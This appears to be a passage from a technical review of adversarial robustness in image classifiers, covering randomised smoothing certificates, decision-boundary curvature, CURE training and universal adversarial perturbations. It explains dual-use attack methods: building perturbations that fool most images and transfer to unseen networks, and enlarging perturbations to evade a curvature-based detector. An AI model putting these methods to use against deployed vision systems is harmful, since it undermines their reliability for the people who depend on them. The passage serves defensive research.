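Training on noise also brings much less adversarial robustness than a strict reading of their argument might suggest. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images during both training and use of a small network. Accuracy on clean images fell from 74.5 to 68.5 per cent, while accuracy under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.03 rose from 0.2 to 25.5 per cent. Part of this gain came from the random noise disrupting the attack's search, and accuracy was only 12.0 per cent when the attack averaged its gradients over many noise draws.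 The most robust CIFAR-10 networks, which are far larger and rely on adversarial training, reach 67.8 per cent at almost the same limit.

### Blur, fog and other corruptions

Cameras and software also blur images, compress them and change their contrast. The standard benchmark for such disturbances is ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich, which applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. To compute its usual score, the mean corruption error, one adds up a classifier's error rates over the five severities for each type of corruption, divides each total by a reference classifier's total for the same type, and averages the ratios.

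Ford and colleagues found that training on noise improved accuracy under some corruptions and reduced it under others. It raised Inception v3's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40.3 to 67.5 per cent, and its average over eleven other corruptions from 45.0 to 52.6 per cent. But accuracy fell from 60.0 to 54.0 per cent in fog and from 45.2 to 39.0 per cent under altered contrast. Adversarial training caused a larger drop on CIFAR-10, from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent under the most severe contrast change.

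The file format also affected accuracy. The noise-trained Inception v3 correctly labelled 57 per cent of images with the strongest Gaussian noise added in memory. It correctly labelled only 10 per cent of the benchmark's published JPEG files with the same corruption, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

Larger and newer models have not solved the problem. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Meta that turn an image into a vector for use in other tasks. They found that the models were generally not robust to nine kinds of everyday editing, such as JPEG compression and brightness changes, and that the shifts in the vectors made later classification less accurate. Fine-tuning improved robustness without making the models less useful.

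The robustness ranking of models that answer questions about images depends on the score used. On the 49 corruptions in *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), models in the Qwen family tend to have a low mean corruption error, partly because they are accurate on clean images. InternVL3.5 has a higher mean corruption error, but does better when the score measures the accuracy lost to corruption relative to the accuracy gained from seeing the image at all. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions on which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated, so higher accuracy on clean images is weak evidence that a model handles corrupted ones well.

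### Randomised smoothing

Besides testing a classifier, noise can be used to build one with a provable minimum distance to its boundary, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) did in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the label that a base classifier, which can be any classifier, gives most often. Others had proposed the method and proved weaker guarantees, but Cohen and colleagues derived the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

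Suppose the base classifier gives label A to a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. An adversary then adds r to the image, so the noisy copies centre on x + r. The proof finds the base classifier for which A loses the most votes:

1. Compare the probability density of each possible noisy copy before and after the shift. The ratio depends only on the copy's position along r, and copies further in that direction become more likely.
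2. In the worst case, the base classifier therefore gives label A to the copies furthest back along r, because these lose the most probability. Its boundary is flat and perpendicular to r.
3. For A to receive a share p of the original copies, this boundary must lie at distance sΦ⁻¹(p) from x.
4. The shift brings the centre closer to the boundary by ‖r‖₂, so A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖r‖₂/s). This is above one half as long as ‖r‖₂ is less than

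R = sΦ⁻¹(p).

No perturbation shorter than R can change the vote. The derivation assumes nothing about the base classifier, which can be a network of any size. With several classes, A can win without an absolute majority. If A's share is p₁ and the runner-up's is p₂, the radius is

R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

For two classes and a flat boundary at distance D, the share is p = 1 − Φ(−D/s) = Φ(D/s). The certified radius is then sΦ⁻¹(Φ(D/s)) = D, which is the true distance. The smoothed classifier is also identical to the base classifier in this case.

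For other shapes, the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. In the corner example, the vote cannot change within 3.3s, although the base classifier errs at 0.32s. In the ball example, the certificate is 2.33s, but the vote doesn't change until the image has moved about 36s. A larger certificate would require more information than the vote share, because a flat boundary with the same share would have its nearest error 2.33s away.

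### Sampling and its costs

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most common label, then another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p, that label's share. The resulting certificate has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong.

The number of samples also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is 3.8s. With s = 0.25 and pixel values between 0 and 1, no image can have a certified radius above 0.95, however robust the classifier is around that image. Stronger noise raises this limit but hides more of the image, so the classifier labels fewer images correctly.

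The base classifier must also work well on noisy images, which an ordinary classifier does not. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet photographs. With this base classifier, 49 per cent of images had both a correct label and a certified radius of at least 0.5, a proportion called the certified accuracy at that radius. A change of length 0.5 could alter one pixel value by half the brightness range, or 1,000 values by about 4 levels out of 255 each.

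Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that, at that speed, certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take over 1,500 hours. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the vote was too close to decide the label for 12 per cent of images.

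No single noise level suits every image, so Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose one for each image. An adversary might alter the image so that the method picks a different level. They prove that the certificate remains valid as long as the level stays constant throughout the certified ball. A second smoothed classifier therefore chooses the level and certifies its choice, and the final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii. This adds about 60 per cent to the computation. On ImageNet, they report relative gains in certified accuracy of 8.6 per cent at radius 0.5 and 17.1 per cent at radius 1.0.

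### Removing the noise before classifying

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids retraining the classifier by placing a separate denoising network in front of it. The denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier, so the proof still applies. At first, the denoisers were not good enough for this method to match classifiers trained on noise.

Diffusion models changed that, because they learn to generate images by removing Gaussian noise, which is the task here. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier, without training either further. They rescaled the noisy image to match the diffusion stage with the same noise level, removed all the noise in one step, and classified the result.

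A diffusion model normally works in hundreds of small steps, but one step gave higher accuracy. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the first step uses all the available information about the original, and each further step adds fresh noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise found that extra steps increase the variance of the result.

Denoising is imperfect, so the classifier sees slightly distorted images. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) therefore searched for noise that makes the denoised images especially misleading, and fine-tuned the classifier on those images (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*). The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each l2 radius.

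| Method | Images tested | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The last row is based on only 100 images, so 74 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, and the lead over 71.1 per cent could be chance. The lead at radius 3.0 is too large to be chance, although an earlier method without a denoiser had already reached 23.4 per cent there. Better classifiers also account for some of the improvement since 2019. Carlini and colleagues used one trained on extra data that labelled 88.6 per cent of clean images correctly.

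These certified accuracies are not far below the best accuracies measured under attack. On CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 0.5, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5 per cent accuracy after fine-tuning the classifier, while the most robust network in the 2026 comparison by Scionis and colleagues had 77.1 per cent accuracy under attack. On ImageNet at radius 3.0, the corresponding figures are 29 and 31.3 per cent. However, the figures describe different classifiers, and the certified ones need thousands of passes per image.

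### Faster certificates

Denoising makes the sampling even slower. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports 25.6 minutes per ImageNet image for smoothing with a diffusion model, compared with 3.0 minutes for plain smoothing. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a local linear approximation of the network, and certifies nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing.

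Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image. They measure how much it overestimates the winning share on separate images, and subtract a safety margin from its prediction. Certification then takes one pass through the network, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of the sampling method. The statistical guarantee covers images drawn from the same distribution as those used to set the margin. An image that an adversary has already altered is not drawn from that distribution, so the second network could predict its vote shares incorrectly.

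A Lipschitz-bounded network can be certified without noise because its design limits how fast the scores can change. If a perturbation of length r can move each score by at most r, a gap of g between the top two scores cannot close until r reaches g/2. One pass through the network therefore gives a certificate that holds with certainty, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*. The restriction has traditionally made such networks less accurate and hard to enlarge. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with one to two billion weights on ImageNet and improved certified accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8 per cent over earlier networks of this kind.

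### Other norms and higher resolutions

The l2 certificate does not depend explicitly on d, but it gives only a weak guarantee in the l-infinity norm. By the inequality between the two norms, an l2 radius R guarantees an l-infinity radius of R/√d. For a colour photograph with R = 0.5, this is 0.0013, or a third of one brightness level out of 255. Common l-infinity tests on ImageNet allow changes of up to four levels, which would require an l2 radius of 6.1. With 100,000 samples, s would have to be at least 1.6 to certify that radius, which is more than the whole brightness range.

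Other kinds of noise don't solve this. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ_∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proved that any noise distribution that guarantees an l-infinity radius ε for every base classifier must have a standard deviation of order ε√d in 99 per cent of the pixel values. In high dimensions, noise this large eventually hides the image.

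Some researchers have described a similar problem for l2, but the upper bound quoted in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) does not show one for Gaussian noise. The paper concludes from the factor 5/√d in this bound that the l2 radius shrinks as d grows. The bound multiplies that factor by a typical length of the noise vector, which is about s√d for Gaussian noise, so the product is about 5s in any dimension.

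Cohen and colleagues point out that higher resolution can even help. Averaging each four-by-four block of pixels in a 224-pixel-wide photograph reduces the noise to a quarter of its strength but keeps the main content. The larger photograph can therefore tolerate about four times as much noise as its 56-pixel-wide version, and its l2 certificate can be four times as large. The l-infinity certificate does not grow, because √d is also four times as large.

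*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) shows that Gaussian noise has the best possible dependence on dimension, up to a constant, among methods that use only the probability of a correct label under noise. A useful l-infinity certificate for large images would have to use more information about the base classifier.

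## The shape of the boundary: flat in most directions, curved in a few

A smoothing certificate has to allow for the worst possible boundary shape, because a vote share under noise gives no information about the actual shape. The proof of the semirandom law requires the boundary to have low curvature. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the boundaries of trained networks near real images. They published a revised version in 2018 as *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*.

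### Cross-sections

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072, so the boundary near it is a surface of 3,071 dimensions. Nobody can draw that, but a plane cuts the surface in a curve. To make such a cross-section near an image x:

1. Compute the adversarial perturbation r*, which ends at z = x + r*, the nearest boundary point.
2. Draw a random direction and remove its component along r*. Since r* meets the boundary at a right angle, the remainder is tangent to the boundary at z. Scale it to length 1 and call it v.
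3. Classify a grid of points in the plane that contains x, r* and v, and colour each point by its label.

Cross-sections of the boundary along random directions look nearly straight, as they did in the 2016 plots. But *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (Moosavi Dezfooli, 2019) also shows cross-sections along other directions, where the boundary bends sharply near an image. Each cross-section covers only one tangent direction, so a full description of the shape needs a formula.

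### Principal curvatures

Let F be the score of the rival class minus the score of the image's own label, so that F = 0 on the boundary between them. The gradient ∇F lists the slopes of F, and the Hessian H is the matrix of its second derivatives. For a tangent direction v of length 1, the curve in the cross-section has curvature

κ(v) = vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖₂ at the point z.

A small step of length t along v changes F by t²vᵀHv/2 to second order, because v is tangent and the first-order change is zero. Moving back to the boundary along the normal changes F by ‖∇F‖₂ per unit of distance, so the boundary is t²κ(v)/2 away from its tangent plane. It bends towards the image if κ(v) is positive and away if κ(v) is negative.

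Consider a two-pixel image at (0, 0) and a boundary where F = x₂ − 1 + 0.1x₁² equals zero. The nearest boundary point is (0, 1), where the gradient has length 1 and the second derivative along x₁ is 0.2. Dividing the second derivative by the gradient's length gives a curvature of 0.2, that of a circle of radius 5. At x₁ = 2, the boundary has dropped from x₂ = 1 to x₂ = 0.6. Multiplying F by ten does not move the boundary, and the calculated curvature stays the same because the Hessian and the gradient both grow tenfold.

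The first principal curvature is the largest value of κ over all tangent directions, the second is the largest over tangent directions perpendicular to that first direction, and so on. They are eigenvalues of the matrix PHP/‖∇F‖₂, where P removes the component along the normal. The curvature in any tangent direction is an average of the principal curvatures, weighted by the squares of the direction's components along the principal directions.

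This average explains why random cross-sections miss the bends. Suppose ten of the 3,071 principal curvatures are 1 and the others are 0. A random tangent direction weights each of them by about 1/3,071, so the curvature in that direction is only about 0.003. The cross-section looks straight, although the boundary bends about 300 times as sharply in ten other directions.

Fawzi and colleagues computed all the principal curvatures of the decision boundary for two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and Network in Network, at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 validation images. On average, the great majority were close to zero. A few were clearly positive or negative, with a bias towards negative values, so the boundary tends to bend away from natural images.

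Part of this bias may come from the choice of measuring point. Because z is the boundary point closest to x, the boundary at z cannot bend around x more sharply than a sphere of radius ‖r*‖₂. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) point out this limit on positive curvature in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*; it does not apply to negative curvature.

Paiton and colleagues also argue that the earlier curvature formulas are wrong. They tested the formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature is one over the radius. For a formula by Poole and colleagues, which matches the one above, they report an average error of 0.1 on a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions. But the formula's matrix has ten eigenvalues, nine equal to 1 and one equal to 0. The zero corresponds to the normal direction and is not a curvature, and counting it as one produces exactly the reported error.

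They report much larger errors for the formula in Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis. Their figures match a calculation that subtracts the squared length of the gradient from every entry of the identity matrix, but the thesis prescribes a different one. The thesis does print P without dividing by that squared length, which would distort the eigenvalues unless the gradient has length 1. This omission doesn't affect the formula for κ(v), and the sphere test is not a good reason to reject the 2018 profile.

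### Connected regions

A network could give each class one connected region or many separate pockets. Szegedy and colleagues' comparison of adversarial examples with the rational numbers suggested pockets. To investigate, Fawzi and colleagues searched for paths between pairs of images with the same label:

1. Check the straight line between the two images at points spaced a ten-thousandth of its length apart.
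2. If any point has a different label, go to the midpoint. If the midpoint itself has a different label, move it into the right region with the smallest possible perturbation.
3. Repeat the procedure on each half of the path.

The experiment tested CaffeNet on three kinds of image pairs, with 1,000 pairs of each kind. Each path started at an ImageNet validation image. It ended at a second validation image with the same label, an image of something else perturbed to receive that label, or random noise perturbed to receive it. The search found paths for all three kinds, with ten intermediate points on average. Three other networks gave similar results.

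Misclassified images therefore seem to belong to the same region as ordinary images of the class. This isn't proven, because the boundary could cross the path between two checked points. The preprint stated that a path always exists, but the published version says only that the evidence hints at it.

The paths were only about 0.01 per cent longer than a straight line. A single detour at the midpoint would add that much length if it moved the path sideways by 0.7 per cent of the distance between the images. Connectedness may therefore be another effect of fragility, because a tiny detour can keep a path inside a label's region if a tiny perturbation can give almost any image that label.

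The regions are not convex, however. A random mixture of two images with the same label kept that label about 80 per cent of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not.

### Detecting perturbed images by curvature

The bias towards negative curvature suggested a way to detect adversarial perturbations. A perturbed image lies just across the boundary from the original. A boundary that bends away from the original therefore bends towards the perturbed image, so the average curvature has the opposite sign when measured from that side.

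On CIFAR-10, the average was negative for 97 per cent of original images with LeNet and 94 per cent with Network in Network. It was positive for 96 and 93 per cent of perturbed images. (The paper's table prints the signs the other way round from its text.)

Moosavi Dezfooli explains that the boundary can bend away from natural images on both sides because these images are so sparse in image space that no two of them face each other across the same piece of boundary.

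Computing every principal curvature is too slow for ImageNet, so Fawzi and colleagues averaged the curvature over random directions. This gives the same mean because a random direction weights all the principal curvatures equally on average. They measured the curvature at the image itself, assuming the boundary was close enough, and averaged over all rival classes. If the result exceeded a threshold, they classified the image as perturbed and guessed that its original label was the rival class with the highest positive curvature.

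The method detected perturbed images with more than 95 per cent accuracy for GoogLeNet at the best threshold. With a threshold of zero, it recovered the original label of 92 per cent of perturbed images for GoogLeNet, 88 per cent for CaffeNet and 74 per cent for VGG-19. It needed no training on perturbed images.

The perturbations came from DeepFool, which stops just past the boundary. When Fawzi and colleagues made them two or five times as long, the detector became less accurate. An adversary who knew about the detector could therefore weaken it by using a larger perturbation than necessary, though the change would be more visible. Fawzi and colleagues proposed using the detector alongside others, which are least accurate on very small perturbations.

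### The linearity hypothesis

In 2014, Goodfellow and his co-authors proposed that networks are fragile because they are too linear. They cited as evidence the success of the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step and is exact for a linear classifier. Nearly flat boundaries don't strengthen this case, because a nonlinear function can also have a flat boundary. Moosavi Dezfooli illustrates this with contour plots of two highly nonlinear functions whose boundaries are straight lines.

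The boundary is only the set of points where F is zero, so its shape does not determine how F varies elsewhere. For example, the boundary of F = (x₂ − 1)(1 + x₁²) is the straight line x₂ = 1. The points (0, 0) and (3, 0) are both at distance 1 from this line, but F is −1 at the first and −10 at the second. At (3, 0), the affine formula gives a distance of 0.86 and a direction that is off by about 31°.

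Comparing attacks of different strengths tests linearity more directly, because on a nearly linear function one step along the gradient should work about as well as many. Moosavi Dezfooli compared a ResNet-18 before and after adversarial fine-tuning (further training on images perturbed by DeepFool). The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attack can change each pixel by up to 4 levels out of 255.

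| Attack | Ordinary training | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, 1 step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool, l-infinity version | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

For the ordinary network, the number of steps made a very large difference, so its loss is far from linear even within this small range. The fine-tuned network behaved much more like a linear function and was more robust. The hypothesis that linearity is the main cause of fragility would suggest the opposite.

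Linear classifiers can also be fragile. The brightness classifier for striped images has a perfectly flat boundary, and its robustness can be arbitrarily small. Deep networks have a further weakness in the few directions where their boundaries curve.

Fawzi and colleagues measured this weakness in the 200 directions in which LeNet's boundary curved most near a batch of training images. Many images share such directions. A random vector projected onto the space they span keeps about 25 per cent of its length, as expected for 200 of 3,072 dimensions. Adversarial perturbations kept 64 per cent, and the difference between two natural images kept only 10 per cent. Noise confined to these 200 directions also changed many more labels than equally strong noise outside them.

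Curvature and sensitivity are related through the boundary's normal. As one moves along a curved direction, the normal tilts toward or directly away from that direction. Adversarial perturbations are parallel to the normals, so the perturbations for images near different parts of the boundary can have large components along the curved directions.

### Curvature and distance

Adversarial fine-tuning also flattened the boundary in random cross-sections. To measure the change in more detail, Moosavi Dezfooli used the Hessian of the loss. The loss measures how bad the network's output is for the true label, and its Hessian describes how the loss curves as the input changes. This curvature is related to the boundary's but not identical to it, because with two classes the boundary is where the loss reaches a certain threshold.

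Many networks are piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of their scores are zero almost everywhere. He therefore compared gradients a finite distance h apart:

Hv ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hv) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h,

where ℓ is the loss, H is now its Hessian, and v is any vector. This detects bends over the distance h that an exact derivative would miss. Averaged over 100 test images, the eigenvalues shrank greatly after fine-tuning, both on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

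A theorem in the thesis shows why curvature should matter. Suppose there are two classes and the loss is exactly quadratic near x. Let c be the increase in loss that changes the label, g the gradient at x, ν the largest eigenvalue of H, and u its eigenvector of length 1. If ν is positive, then

(‖g‖₂/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖₂ ≤ (|g·u|/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1).

A perturbation of length a can raise the loss by at most ‖g‖₂a + νa²/2. This must reach c, and solving for a gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, we move along u in whichever direction raises the loss and find where it has risen by c.

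If ‖g‖₂ = 1, c = 1 and g·u = 0.5, the distance is between 0.62 and 0.78 when ν = 2, and between 0.39 and 0.44 when ν = 8. As ν approaches zero, the bounds approach 1 and 2. Lower curvature therefore means greater robustness, other things being equal.

The bounds are equal when g is parallel to u. On CIFAR-10, the absolute cosine of the angle between g and u averaged 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards, compared with about 0.02 for two random vectors.

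### Training for low curvature

Fine-tuning on perturbed images changes many things at once, so lower curvature could be a side effect. In 2019, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi, Uesato and Frossard tested whether low curvature itself increases robustness by training networks directly for it. Their method, curvature regularisation (CURE), adds a curvature penalty to the loss.

A natural penalty is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. It equals the average of ‖Hv‖₂² over random Gaussian vectors v, but estimating it well requires many vectors. Only a few eigenvalues are large, and the gradient points roughly along the direction of greatest curvature. CURE therefore uses one direction per image. With z now denoting the signs of the gradient's entries, scaled to length 1, training minimises

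ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖₂².

The constant λ, which sets the strength of the penalty, was 4 for ResNet-18 and 8 for a larger WideResNet. Fine-tuning lasted 20 passes over the data, and the step length h rose from 0 to 1.5 during the first five. With brightness on a scale of 0 to 255, a step of length 1.5 moves each pixel by less than 0.03 of a level. The attacks could move each pixel by 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and 12 on SVHN, so CURE is not equivalent to training on the attacked images.

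The table gives the results under projected gradient descent, as Moosavi Dezfooli reports them.

| Network and data | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
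| ResNet-18, SVHN | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.9% |
| | CURE | 91.1% | 28.4% |
| | Adversarial | 93% | 33% |

The thesis calls the two methods comparable, but CURE's accuracy under attack is 4 to 8 points lower than that of adversarial training. CURE takes less computation, because its penalty needs two backward passes through the network and a strong attack usually needs about ten. On CIFAR-10, both methods do far worse than later networks. The two most robust networks in the 2026 comparison by Scionis and colleagues had 67.8 per cent accuracy under attack at the same limit.

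A penalty on gradients could also have hidden the gradients from the attack without moving the boundary. Moosavi Dezfooli tested the WideResNet for this. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy only from 41.4 to 41.1 per cent, and accuracy was 44.5 per cent under an attack that doesn't use gradients. The gain in robustness therefore seems to be real.

He concluded that lower curvature drives the robustness gained from adversarial training and is not just a by-product. The experiment is good evidence that lower curvature contributes, because the penalty alone raised accuracy under attack from zero to about 40 per cent and produced a curvature profile much like that of adversarial training. It does not show that curvature is the whole cause, because the penalty could also have made the gradient smaller, which raises robustness in the theorem too. The thesis suggests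 that higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings might explain the remaining gap to adversarial training.

### Adversarial subspaces

Paiton and colleagues looked for an adversarial subspace around each image, spanned by several perpendicular directions in which the boundary is close. An optimiser first searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. It then searches for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then the shortest perpendicular to both, and so on. The pixel values of every perturbed image must stay between 0 and 1.

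Some earlier methods constructed perpendicular vectors and then clipped pixel values to the allowed range, which changes the vectors' directions. When Paiton and colleagues repeated one such procedure on 100 images of handwritten digits, no two of the resulting vectors were exactly perpendicular.

They tested two residual networks, ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. For all 100 CIFAR-10 images they tried, the search reached its limit of 50 directions. The table gives the share of images for which a direction needed a perturbation longer than the stated l2 length, calculated from the accuracies they report for one pair of networks.

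| Direction | Ordinary: over 0.1 | Ordinary: over 0.25 | Adversarial: over 0.5 | Adversarial: over 1 | Adversarial: over 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 54% | 2% | 72% | 40% | 3% |
| 2nd | 66% | 5% | 93% | 60% | 6% |
| 5th | 83% | 8% | 96% | 72% | 15% |
| 10th | 88% | 11% | 96% | 81% | 19% |

For the network with ordinary training, a perturbation of length 0.25 was enough to change the label of 89 per cent of images even in the tenth direction. Adversarial training moved the boundary several times further away, but the distance still grew slowly from one direction to the next. The perturbations became visible at about the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network and beyond the 50th for the ordinary one.

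The fifty directions in which the boundary is close suggest that it bends around the image, even though it looks flat along most random directions. In an affine classifier with ten classes, each of the other nine classes has one flat boundary with the image's class. Ignoring the pixel limits, an exact search would use up the nine normals after at most nine directions, and any further perpendicular direction would leave the score gaps unchanged.

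To check whether the boundary approaches the image only in narrow spikes along these directions, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions within each subspace and measured the distance to the boundary along each. The distances grew smoothly with the subspace's dimension, and in most cases the boundary was not much further away between the chosen directions than along them. The researchers conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions, contrary to the view that they are isolated points or the result of sharp protrusions.

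Paiton and colleagues may have somewhat underestimated the distances between the chosen directions, because they left out directions in which the boundary lay outside the permitted pixel range. The boundary is probably further away than average in those directions, which could be more than half of the total for the ordinary network.

Digits gave a partly different result. The search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95 per cent of the images, probably because their pixels are already close to the limits of the brightness range. The results varied little across five training runs from different random starting weights.

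Paiton and colleagues then measured curvature in versions of the CIFAR-10 networks with smooth units, which have proper second derivatives. The boundary was more curved within adversarial subspaces than within random ones, and adversarial training reduced the curvature. The reduction was greater near adversarial examples than at boundary points between two natural images. For ordinary networks the average curvature near natural images tended to be negative, as in the 2018 study.

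Adversarial training also made the mix of neighbouring classes more varied for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in ResNet-50, but for only six in the larger network. This effect is therefore less certain than the change in distance and curvature.

### Training or architecture

In their 2017 review, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard left open whether flat boundaries come from the optimiser, which adjusts the weights, or from the architecture, the network's design. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected distance and curvature far more than the architecture did. The two ordinary networks had similar boundaries despite their different sizes, but adversarial training considerably changed the boundary of either design. Work on CURE had already shown that training can change the curvature of a fixed design.

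Depth alone does not guarantee a flat boundary. Fawzi and colleagues cite a result by Poole and colleagues that in networks with random weights, the largest principal curvatures grow exponentially with depth.

These findings make it unlikely that architecture is the only cause, but they do not show that the optimiser is responsible. Adversarial training and CURE change the loss that the optimiser minimises. Isolating the optimiser's effect would require training the same network on the same images and loss with different optimisers, then comparing the boundaries. Paiton and colleagues did not do this. Both of their CIFAR-10 designs were also residual networks, so architecture could still matter more when the designs are very different.

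The training data and the size of the network may also affect how flat the boundary is. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) examines how closely a network's gradients at its training images align with the images themselves. Adding more altered copies of the training images reduced this alignment in a digit network, while greater capacity increased it in residual networks on CIFAR-10. This is only indirect evidence about flatness, because the study did not measure curvature at the boundary.

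## Universal perturbations: one change that fools most images

An adversary normally has to compute a new perturbation for each image to change its label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that one fixed vector can often change the label of most photographs.

They call a vector v universal for a classifier f if it meets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P(f(x + v) ≠ f(x)) ≥ 1 − δ,

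where x is an image drawn from the data distribution. The number ξ limits the size of v, and 1 − δ is the required fooling rate. The fooling rate counts every changed label, including labels that were wrong to begin with, so it differs from the loss of accuracy.

### Building the vector

The algorithm starts with v = 0 and a sample of images, then proceeds as follows:

1. Take the next image x in the sample. If x + v already has a different label from x, skip it.
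2. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest further vector that changes the label of x + v, and add this vector to v.
3. If v now exceeds the size limit, replace it with the nearest vector that doesn't. Under the l2 norm, this shrinks v to length ξ. Under the l-infinity norm, it clips every entry to between −ξ and ξ.
4. After each pass through the sample, measure the fooling rate on it. Stop once the rate reaches 1 − δ.

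Suppose two images have two pixels each. The label of the first changes when its first pixel rises by 1, and the label of the second changes when its second pixel rises by 1. The algorithm adds (1, 0) for the first image and (0, 1) for the second, which gives v = (1, 1), with length 1.41. If ξ is 1.5, v changes both labels. If ξ is 1.2, step 3 shrinks v to (0.85, 0.85), which changes neither label, although (1, 0) would have changed the first.

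The algorithm is therefore not guaranteed to find the best vector, or to stop at all. Moosavi Dezfooli compares it to a random search that looks at one image at a time, which can fail to converge, but the algorithm found solutions for all the networks he tried.

### Fooling rates and transfer

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested universal perturbations on six ImageNet networks. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, they limited each perturbation's l2 norm to 2,000 or its l-infinity norm to 10. Both limits are about 4 per cent of the average norm of a photograph, and the resulting changes were hard to see. They computed each perturbation from 10,000 training images, ten per class, and tested it on 50,000 others.

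Under the l2 limit, the vectors changed between 82.0 and 90.3 per cent of the labels, depending on the network. The next table gives the rates under the l-infinity limit. Each row shows a vector's rate on the network it was computed for, and its highest and lowest rates on the other five.

| Computed for | Same network | Best result on another network | Worst result on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
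| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 74.0% (VGG-F) | 39.9% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 71.8% (CaffeNet) | 42.1% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% (VGG-19) | 55.8% (CaffeNet) |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 73.5% (VGG-16) | 53.6% (GoogLeNet) |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 46.2% (VGG-F) | 39.2% (VGG-16) |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 50.5% (GoogLeNet) | 45.5% (VGG-19) |

Every vector changed at least 39 per cent of the labels, even on networks it was not computed for. Transfer was strongest between similar designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. An adversary could therefore attack a network without access to it, though with less success.

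Later methods raised these rates. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) trains a separate network to produce a vector that fools a set of known networks. To help the vector also fool unknown networks, the training targets only the known networks' first layer, where different designs compute similar features. The average fooling rate on the known networks was 93.36 per cent, compared with 82.16 per cent for the best earlier method.

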